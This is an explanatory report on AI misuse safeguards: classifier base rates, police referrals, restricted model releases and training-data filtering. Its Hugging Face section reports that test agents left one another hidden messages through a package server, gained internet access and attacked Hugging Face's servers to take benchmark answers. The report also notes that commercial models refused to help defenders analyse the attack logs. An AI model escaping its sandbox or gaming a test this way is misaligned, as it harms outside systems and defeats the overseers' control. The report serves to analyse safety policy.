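The classifier flags 990 of the 1,000 planners. It also flags 0.1 per cent of the other 999,999,000 users, which is 999,999 people, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. Most flags are wrong because planners are so rare, even though the classifier is good at detecting them. A flag raises the chance that a user is a planner about a thousandfold, but that chance starts at one in a million.

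Before any check, the odds that a user is planning harm are 1 to 999,999. The first check flags 99% of users planning harm and 0.1% of innocent users, so a flag multiplies the odds by 990 (0.99 ÷ 0.001), to about 1 to 1,010. To reach even odds, later checks must together be about a thousand times more likely to flag a user planning harm than an innocent one.

Human review can supply much of this. Suppose reviewers refer 95 per cent of the planners they see and 1 per cent of the innocent people for investigation, and the investigation has the same error rates.

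| Stage | Planners remaining | Innocent people remaining | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the classifier | 990 | 999,999 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | 941 | 10,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| After investigation | 893 | 100 | About 9 in 10 |

If the company called the police after the first review, most of the people it reported would be innocent. If it waited until after the investigation, most would be planners, but by then it would have missed 107 of the original 1,000.

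The table's figures are calculated as if each stage made its mistakes independently, but a crime writer's detailed murder plot may mislead the classifier, the reviewer and the investigator for the same reason. If the two human stages each wrongly passed on 10 per cent of innocent people instead of 1 per cent, about 10,000 innocent people would remain at the end alongside the 893 planners.

Monitoring with this accuracy would invade the privacy of a million innocent people. Reviewers would have to read their conversations, some of which are presumably about illness, marriage or a violent relative. At five minutes per person, one round of flags would take about 83,000 hours to review, or a 40-hour week for about 2,100 reviewers. More flags would follow, because people use the service every day.

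A stricter classifier would spare most of them. If it flagged one innocent person in 100,000 and caught only 80 per cent of planners, reviewers would receive 800 planners and about 10,000 innocent people, roughly the mixture that human review produced in the table. About 990,000 people would keep their conversations private, but the classifier would miss 200 planners instead of 10.

The right setting depends on what a flag leads to. A company can reasonably refuse an answer on much weaker evidence than it needs for a police referral, because a mistaken refusal wastes a user's time, while a mistaken referral may send armed officers to her door. The setting also depends on what the classifier looks for. Among people who write that they will shoot up a named building and then that they have a new gun, the proportion who mean it must be far higher than one in a million. Among people who ask how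 to grow a virus, the proportion who intend harm may be very small, since most are presumably scientists or students.

### What the companies' numbers reveal

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. With over a billion users, that is at most about one for every five million people. If there were 1,000 planners in that period and every referral named one, OpenAI would have found about a fifth of them. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

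OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports as evidence. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his son, aged eight, and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

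His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators couldn't tell whether he was developing a plan or continuing a story that ChatGPT had helped write. The published facts don't show whether the referral saved a child's life or put a man in jail for nearly two months over something he would never have done.

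Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, or about 11 per cent of appeals, up from about 3 per cent.

The rise in reversals suggests that some of the extra bans were careless, but it does not give an error rate. Appeals came to fewer than 4 per cent of bans, and some people who could have won an appeal may have opened another account instead. The totals also cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so they are almost useless for judging how well its software recognises a violent plan. The same page has no count of reports to the police about violence.

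Both companies do count their reports of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house. Anthropic made 15,079 in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI made 126,597, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. Of Anthropic's reports, 12,614 came from hash matching, which detects known illegal images. A match needs little interpretation, so these large numbers aren't evidence that software can judge intent.

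OpenAI also received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations in the first half of 2026, up from the 75 it reported for the second half of 2025. Anthropic received only two in that earlier period. The referrals OpenAI made on its own initiative in three months outnumbered all government requests for content in the previous six months.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, with data on violence prevention and how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referral counts by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends. The most useful additions would be how many flags reviewers dismissed and how many referrals were mistaken.

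### Deterrence and silence

Counts of bans and referrals don't show how many attacks monitoring prevented, and they leave out attackers who gave up for fear of detection. The companies' threat reports provide a little more information by describing organised misuse. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), OpenAI's February 2026 report covered romance scammers, criminals posing as law firms, and a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister.

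ChatGPT refused. The user later returned to have it edit status reports, which, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without the company's model. The refusal seems to have kept him from using one tool, and OpenAI learned about the wider operation because he kept coming back. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how, in August, an investigation that started with AI-generated social media posts led the company to a fake think tank promoting Russia. That campaign seems to have reached few people. In both cases monitoring was more useful for finding out what an adversary was doing than for stopping it.

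Monitoring may also deter people from harmless speech. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that fewer people read Wikipedia's articles on terrorism-related subjects after newspapers revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Reading those articles was legal, and students and worried citizens had good reasons to do so. Chatbot users have more reason to hold back, since they often explain why they are asking. A man frightened by his own violent thoughts might not mention them to Claude after reading about the Florida arrest, and so lose a chance to be talked out of them.

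### Studying use without reading individual chats

A company can find out whether people are using a new model for fraud, or which subjects its classifiers miss, by looking for patterns across many conversations without needing to know who wrote them. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this purpose and described it publicly in December 2024.

Clio first has an AI model note a few features of each conversation, such as its topic, leaving out names and other private details. It then groups conversations with similar notes and writes a title and short description for each group. Clio discards groups that include too few people, because a description of three users might identify them. Another automated check looks for any remaining private information. Analysts see the descriptions and how common each group is, and don't need to open the conversations themselves.

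Analyzing many conversations together can reveal abuse that isn't visible in any single one. Anthropic used its Clio tool to find a network of accounts that produced search engine spam with similarly structured prompts, although each conversation looked acceptable alone. This analysis can also help correct a classifier by revealing a large group of harmless conversations that it flags or a harmful group that it misses.

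It is much less useful for finding a lone attacker. Discarding small groups protects privacy by hiding unusual individuals, including someone planning a school shooting. If analysts find a harmful group and want to ban its members, somebody has to connect the description back to accounts, which removes the privacy protection. Software still processes every conversation in the first step, so users must trust the company not to use the notes for anything else.

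### The argument over monitoring

The main attraction of monitoring is that the vaccine researcher keeps a capable assistant, while the company acts only against people who give it a reason to. The company can match its response to the evidence, from refusing a single answer to closing an account or calling the police. It can also change its rules without retraining the model, as OpenAI did after Tumbler Ridge.

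Supporters of monitoring can also argue that a company that knows of a likely murder has some duty to warn people, as therapists in many places do when a patient threatens someone. But a therapist knows her patient and can ask what he meant, whereas OpenAI's reviewers decide from text alone about users they have never met, in almost every country.

Civil liberties objections are strongest against police referrals. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to demand the content of someone's conversations, but a company can volunteer it without a judge's approval. OpenAI's referrals outnumber governments' requests for content, so volunteering is now the more common route. The companies set the thresholds for referral, apply them and don't publish most of the results.

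The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* warns that if Canada responds to Tumbler Ridge with a law built mainly around reporting users, the law would raise privacy concerns and problems under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. It recommends instead that companies be required to assess risks, publish their plans for reducing them and answer to an independent regulator. A legal duty to report could also lead companies to report more people on weaker evidence if they are penalized for failing to report but not for false alarms.

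Other objections concern sending police to users. Futurism, a technology news site, asked how OpenAI would protect people from "swatters", who could pose as someone else and type violent threats to get that person's home raided. It also asked how the company works out where users are. Many of its readers feared that armed police would escalate a mental health crisis. A company could reduce these dangers by checking who controls an account and contacting crisis services where they exist, but both steps require it to learn more about the user.

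These objections are weaker against automated checks that end in a refusal. Such checks still expose conversations to software and sometimes deny a scientist an answer, but they don't send police to anyone's home. They are also the most important part of monitoring for dangerous biology, where a skilled attacker would avoid stating his purpose and might need the model's help to succeed. Police referrals suit nearly the opposite case, a person who announces a shooting he could carry out without AI. Anyone alarmed by the Florida arrest can also switch to an open-weight model on their own computer.

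## Anthropic's restricted release of its strongest models

Anthropic sells its strongest model as two products, Fable and Mythos, which launched on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Any paying customer can use Fable, but classifiers stop it from answering many questions about cybersecurity and biology. Mythos answers more of those questions, but only people and organisations Anthropic has approved can use it.

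Blocked biology questions still usually go to Opus 5, and blocked cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8, another weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. On other subjects, Fable and Mythos perform almost identically. In a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 75.3 per cent. They can differ much more on hacking. When Anthropic tested the first version, Fable 5, on hacking tasks with the weaker model switched off, Fable made no progress, although nobody in that test was trying to get past the classifiers.

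The cap therefore limits what the public can access, while the model itself keeps its full capabilities. Anthropic relaxes the classifiers for customers whose identity and work it has checked, then monitors how they use the extra access.

### From GPT-2 to Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two recent graduates of Brown University had already published their own replica in August. Anthropic, by contrast, has never published Claude's weights, so it can give one customer more access than another and withdraw that access later.

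Anthropic's *System Card* (7 April 2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable model so far. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them, so it could help defenders repair programs and attackers break into them. Anthropic at first gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that defend or maintain critical software. Members included Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, according to The Star's *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review put the membership at about 50 organisations in May, and TechSpot put it at about 150 in June.

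On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for the Glasswing members. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a public version. Anthropic now had stronger classifiers. Outsiders competing for a bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic conceded that it probably can't prevent such jailbreaks completely, but it hopes to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone uses them widely.

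By 13 June the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Presumably it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it couldn't block only them.

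Trusted cyber defenders were the first to regain access to Mythos 5 (Constantin, 27 June 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). By 1 July, after a cybersecurity review, the government had cleared both Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*).

### How Anthropic decides who gets Mythos

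Security workers apply through a scheme that Anthropic reorganised in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
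| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes her security work. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. For the two higher levels it must also confirm that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts their network connections. These requirements matter because a thief who takes over an approved account gets all the access its owner was approved for.

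Red Team Access also requires evidence of experience. An established testing firm can show an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and proof of recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

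Approval does not prove what a person will do with the model. A hired tester and a criminal may use the same technique on the same kind of server, and the difference is whether the owner agreed. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but it would rarely be able to check.

Anthropic keeps records of what approved users ask. It retains traffic on its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, for 30 days by default, and says it logs each time a person looks at the data. Some organisations are exempt from retention. For the others, the scheme requires that people be able to review what the software flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support such review, so its customers can join only if they have an exemption.

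Approved users at every level still face refusals for extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Companies can't yet offer a product that lets their own customers query Mythos directly. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days. Anthropic can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

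Security approval does not lift the restrictions on biology, which has a separate programme. In August, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists on its academic plan to Opus-class models and had only just enrolled the first participants in its programme for life scientists. That programme was still invitation-only in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Researchers can now apply to join it.

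Biologists outside the restricted release had reason to want access to Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic's protein designers found that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster. Mythos-class models also outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

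Since August, business customers have been able to have Mythos scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs. They can't prompt it directly, so they can't ask it to write an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also describes plans to put Mythos inside the security products that hospitals and utilities already use. Indirect access requires less vetting of individual users, but it suits routine repairs better than investigations in which each question depends on the last answer.

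### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI opened its restricted tools to more people from the start. In April 2026 it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that refuses fewer requests, and planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

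OpenAI offered the next generation, GPT-5.5, at three levels of access. Everyone got the ordinary model, verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, and a smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorised test attacks. OpenAI told customers that buying a contract wouldn't guarantee access. One of its criteria was the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is vague enough to justify almost any decision.

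Individuals go through a government ID check and further identity checks. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, and those without one return to the standard level, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI now calls the tiers Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

The two companies' schemes have grown more alike since Anthropic began accepting individuals, but they have differed over work for clients. Anthropic can approve a security firm to use Mythos for a customer if the customer receives only finished work, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rules barred members from extending their access to customers. For biology, OpenAI asks for a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The vaccine researcher could easily meet those conditions if she worked at a university, but probably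 not if she worked alone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls this model Internal Model 1, the company was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. In this test, an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran on virtual computers without direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet.

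During training in May, agents had discovered that they could leave one another messages on this server and make it send internet requests for them. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on the server in early July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the messages, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents had a message board and internet access again.

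Two days later an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that their owners had left exposed online. Agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to run commands on dozens of its servers. They were looking for ExploitGym's answers. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

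Many of the agents already had the hidden answer but carried on because they wrongly believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. The research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged messages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

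A limit on release couldn't have prevented this, because the model had no outside users. OpenAI had also left off the protections it applies to its public products. It later found that running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test. It also estimated that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the incident in mind. Still, it suggests that internal monitoring could have helped where withholding the model did not. OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

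Restricting release may even make this kind of accident more likely. To decide which customers can safely have a model, a developer has to find out what the model can do with its safeguards reduced, which is partly why OpenAI was running its tests. A cap on training would avoid the danger because there would be no such model to test.

Restrictions on commercial models also hindered Hugging Face's own staff. They first sent more than 17,000 recorded events to commercial models for analysis, but the models blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware and finished in hours what would usually take days.

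Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that this is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have their own model ready before an attack. Approval for access would also help, but only if defenders already have it when an attack begins. The intruders moved through several of Hugging Face's systems over a single weekend, and Anthropic's target for granting even its fastest level of access is now two days.

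### How long the head start lasts

Anthropic describes the restricted release of Mythos Preview as a way to give defenders time to repair software before attackers get a similar model. How much time they get depends mainly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, since anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The latest estimate, from 16 October 2026, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. It comes from *Open-weight models*, a research collection by Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. In August, UK AISI had estimated four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The lag in general capability is shorter. In May, Epoch AI found that it had averaged four months since the start of the year.

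If the October estimate holds for Mythos Preview, open-weight models should have reached its level of hacking skill in October or November 2026. Anthropic's restrictions on that level of ability would then protect little, although Mythos 5.2 is well ahead of it. The estimate is an average for a whole field, so a particular skill could spread faster or more slowly. Attackers may also reach that level earlier by stealing a model's weights or jailbreaking Fable. Competitors could train their own models on Fable's answers, so Anthropic's classifiers also check for attempts to do this.

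Defenders seem to have used the time well. By June, users of Mythos Preview had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to TechSpot. But a flaw stays dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software and may struggle to keep up with a flood of reports. In August, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund of Claude credits to help, after donating $4 million in cash to open-source security organisations.

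Repairs can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new reveals where the flaw was. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 had turned published repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A head start of half a year is valuable for software that updates itself within days, but much less so for hospital or power station equipment that may go years without an update.

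### Who chooses the defenders

There is a strong case for letting defenders go first with a skill like finding flaws, because a defender who repairs a program protects everyone who installs the new version. A general release of Mythos would have let attackers start looking for flaws on the same day as defenders, while withholding it entirely would have left those 10,000 flaws for anyone to find once an open-weight model was capable enough.

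Anthropic, a private company, chose who got access first, and it started with some of the largest companies in the world, including Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Early members signed confidentiality agreements, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, asked Anthropic to reconsider them because outsiders might need the findings. Anthropic replied that the partners had asked for confidentiality, and in May it told them they could generally share what they found. That was a sensible change, but for the first month everyone else's protection had depended on what private contracts allowed the partners to share.

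The security practitioner Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's vetting to banks' "know your customer" checks. Banks also learn what a customer normally does so that they can spot unusual activity, and they look harder at risky customers. The law requires banks to make these checks, and regulators supervise them, while Anthropic writes and applies its own criteria. The only remedy it offers rejected applicants is to apply again. Helton can't tell whether Anthropic vets applicants out of concern for safety or to avoid liability for attacks.

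More government involvement would not necessarily make the choice fairer. In June the US government excluded every foreign national, including those who defend American systems. The government also helps review applications for Specialized Access, so a foreign electricity company that wants to use that access to test its own grid needs the cooperation of a state that may be unfriendly to it. Publishing figures on refusals and allowing appeals to someone outside Anthropic would address more of the objection, with little loss of security.

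Open-weight models also limit Anthropic's power, since a defender it turns away today can probably get similar help from a downloaded model in about half a year. But by then Anthropic will usually have a stronger model and will again be deciding who may use it.

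## Filtering dangerous biology out of training data

Restricted release leaves the dangerous ability in the model, so the developer has to guard it. Filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that ability. If a developer could remove only the dangerous part of biology, the vaccine researcher would keep a capable assistant, nobody would need to check her questions, and there would be much less reason to cap general capability. The protection would also stay with an open-weight model after publication.

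Some companies already filter training data but reveal little about it. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the training data of an open-weight model it released in 2025, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI told the magazine that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. Most of the published numbers therefore come from experiments on much smaller models.

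### Building and testing a filter

A developer first has to decide what counts as dangerous. Researchers usually avoid real weapons knowledge and use a stand-in, WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons, such as bioterrorism and the genetic engineering of viruses. The answers are fairly harmless in themselves. The same project collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology, which can serve as examples of what to remove and what to keep.

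Next, software has to sort hundreds of millions of training documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, used an AI model to extract technical terms from the 24,453 papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, stayed in the training data. For some models the researchers removed all the other documents, and for others they kept the ones a classifier rated safe. Even the most thorough version of the filtering added less than 1 per cent to the compute needed for training.

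Accurately identifying dangerous documents is difficult. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried six kinds of classifier at Anthropic. The most accurate one needed too much compute to run on the whole training set, so they tried it as a second step after one that needed less. The resulting model scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the AI-written documents they had used to compare the classifiers were too unlike real web pages.

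The developer replaces the flagged documents with an equal amount of other text and trains a model from scratch. To measure the effect of filtering, researchers also train a model on the unfiltered data and give both models the same tests, some on the removed subject and some on unrelated skills.

### The Deep Ignorance results

O'Brien and colleagues, most of whom worked at EleutherAI or UK AISI, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their two main filters each removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage of pretraining. In a shorter final stage with more specialised text, the strict filter removed 9.36 per cent of documents and the looser one, which used the classifier at that stage, removed 4.96 per cent.

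| Score, per cent | No filter | Strict filter | Looser filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, each answer rated separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

Random guessing scores about 25 per cent on both biology tests. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, filtering lowered their scores to roughly that level. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, filtering removed only about half of the score above chance. Some of the rest may come from test-taking skill, since always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

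Filtering reduced the models' general knowledge only slightly. The strict filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and the looser one barely lowered it. The model trained with the looser filter had a higher average score, but mostly because of one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so this is weak evidence that filtering makes a model better.

The filtered models also resisted deliberate further training on up to about 300 million tokens of related biology, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid the main alternative safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not very much, because anyone who can do a little further training can usually do more. They expect getting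 good training material to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they cover only a harmless stand-in for the dangerous knowledge.

The filter failed when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. Given the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. An AI agent that can search the web is always in this position. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such an agent may add little danger, because its user could have run the search herself. That is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring if the agent can read and combine hundreds of papers that the user wouldn't understand.

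Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. Filtering and circuit breaking together still failed against someone who both trained the model further and supplied the text. The researchers also added false biology to the training data, hoping that false knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge, but this often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology.

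### Narrower cuts

Anthropic's experiment had a weaker effect. In a model the company describes only as medium-sized, filtering lowered accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the score above chance. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics or ordinary science. They could remove more by setting a stricter threshold, but this also harmed performance in other subjects, mainly ordinary chemistry and biology.

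Removing whole documents discards useful text, because an article about farming may contain only a single sentence about disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It did slightly worse in biology and not measurably worse in other subjects.

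This precision depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled a small share of the tokens, the filter became much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, but this lowered performance in every area.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) keep the dangerous text in the training data and try to confine what the model learns from it. They add small modules to the network, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Text on virology always updates the virology module and only sometimes the rest of the model. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text. This worked about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. It also took only one training run, while filtering would need five to produce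 the same set of models.

Removing the modules worked better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. On the removed subjects, the filtered model performed like an ordinary model that had received 85 per cent of its training, while the model without its modules performed like one that had received 60 per cent, so even that model still had considerable ability in those subjects. A company filtering trillions of words would presumably miss some documents too, though probably fewer than half.

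### Biology models trained without certain viruses

Developers have gone further with specialised models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of prose. Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, learned from 9 trillion DNA base pairs, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus. This excluded viruses of people, livestock and crops. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling human viruses and predicting their properties.

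*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Evo 2 could identify which mutations help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. It did no better than chance. After further training on other human viruses, it scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a specialised tool scored 0.8. For this task, then, excluding the data withheld a capability that a scientist or an attacker could get in better form elsewhere. Black and colleagues warn that limiting such models may also slow vaccine design, which matters most during an epidemic.

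Some of the excluded knowledge may have survived in Evo 2's inner layers. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, found signals there that predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as another model trained on unfiltered data. The comparison doesn't show how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. The predictions were also poor, with a correlation of about 0.2 (1 would be perfect), which the researchers consider far too low for reliable misuse.

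In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same design with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They then tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much on other proteins. By this measure, the filter greatly reduced the gains on viral proteins with almost no effect on the rest.

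The loss in performance varied much more among the viruses. Most of it was in predictions for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for influenza hardly changed. The unfiltered models had been best at predicting retrovirus sequences, which probably explains why the loss was largest there. Further training on viral sequences restored nearly all the lost performance at little cost, and most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control who gets the models or the data.

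A filter restrains only the developers who choose to use it. *Protein Set Transformer*, a model for studying viruses, would have been of little use to virologists without viral proteins in its training data. Its developers considered the danger and included them, judging the risk low partly because only 0.2 per cent of the viruses in their data infect humans.

### What legitimate biologists lose

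The small losses in these experiments partly reflect what the researchers chose to measure. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college questions to check that their models kept ordinary biology, but they left out virology and medical genetics because both overlapped too much with the knowledge they were trying to remove. The results are therefore encouraging for fields like botany but provide almost no evidence about how useful the models would be to a virologist.

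WMDP-Bio itself contains questions that a legitimate scientist might ask. One is about which viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells. A gene therapist needs to know this, but the test counts a model's inability to answer as a success. A filtered model probably couldn't answer the vaccine researcher's question about a poorly growing virus either.

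The strict filter was also crude. It removed 8.42 per cent of the main training set. In another version of the experiment, O'Brien and colleagues removed only documents that the classifier rated more likely dangerous than not, which made up 0.94 per cent. The classifier therefore rated about eight in nine of the documents the strict filter removed as probably harmless.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that filtering training data seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A developer can probably make a model bad at virology, but making it bad only at the virology an attacker would want is much harder.

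A filtered model may also fail without warning. When Rathi and Radford asked theirs about health, some answers were nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria, and others were fluent but completely wrong. By contrast, a scientist who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere, and the developer can lift the refusal once the scientist proves who she is.

Refusals also block routine research, as the BioSecBench-Refusal tests showed. Filtering could in theory reduce this problem, since a model without dangerous knowledge should require fewer refusals. Rathi and Radford found that the effect depends on the filtering method. They trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with whole documents removed from its training data refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. The model with only individual tokens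 removed refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase on other questions.

Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data filtered to remove medical text could still recognise such text well, but even the better model struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer would therefore find it hard to teach such a model to refuse questions about epidemics but attempt those about strokes.

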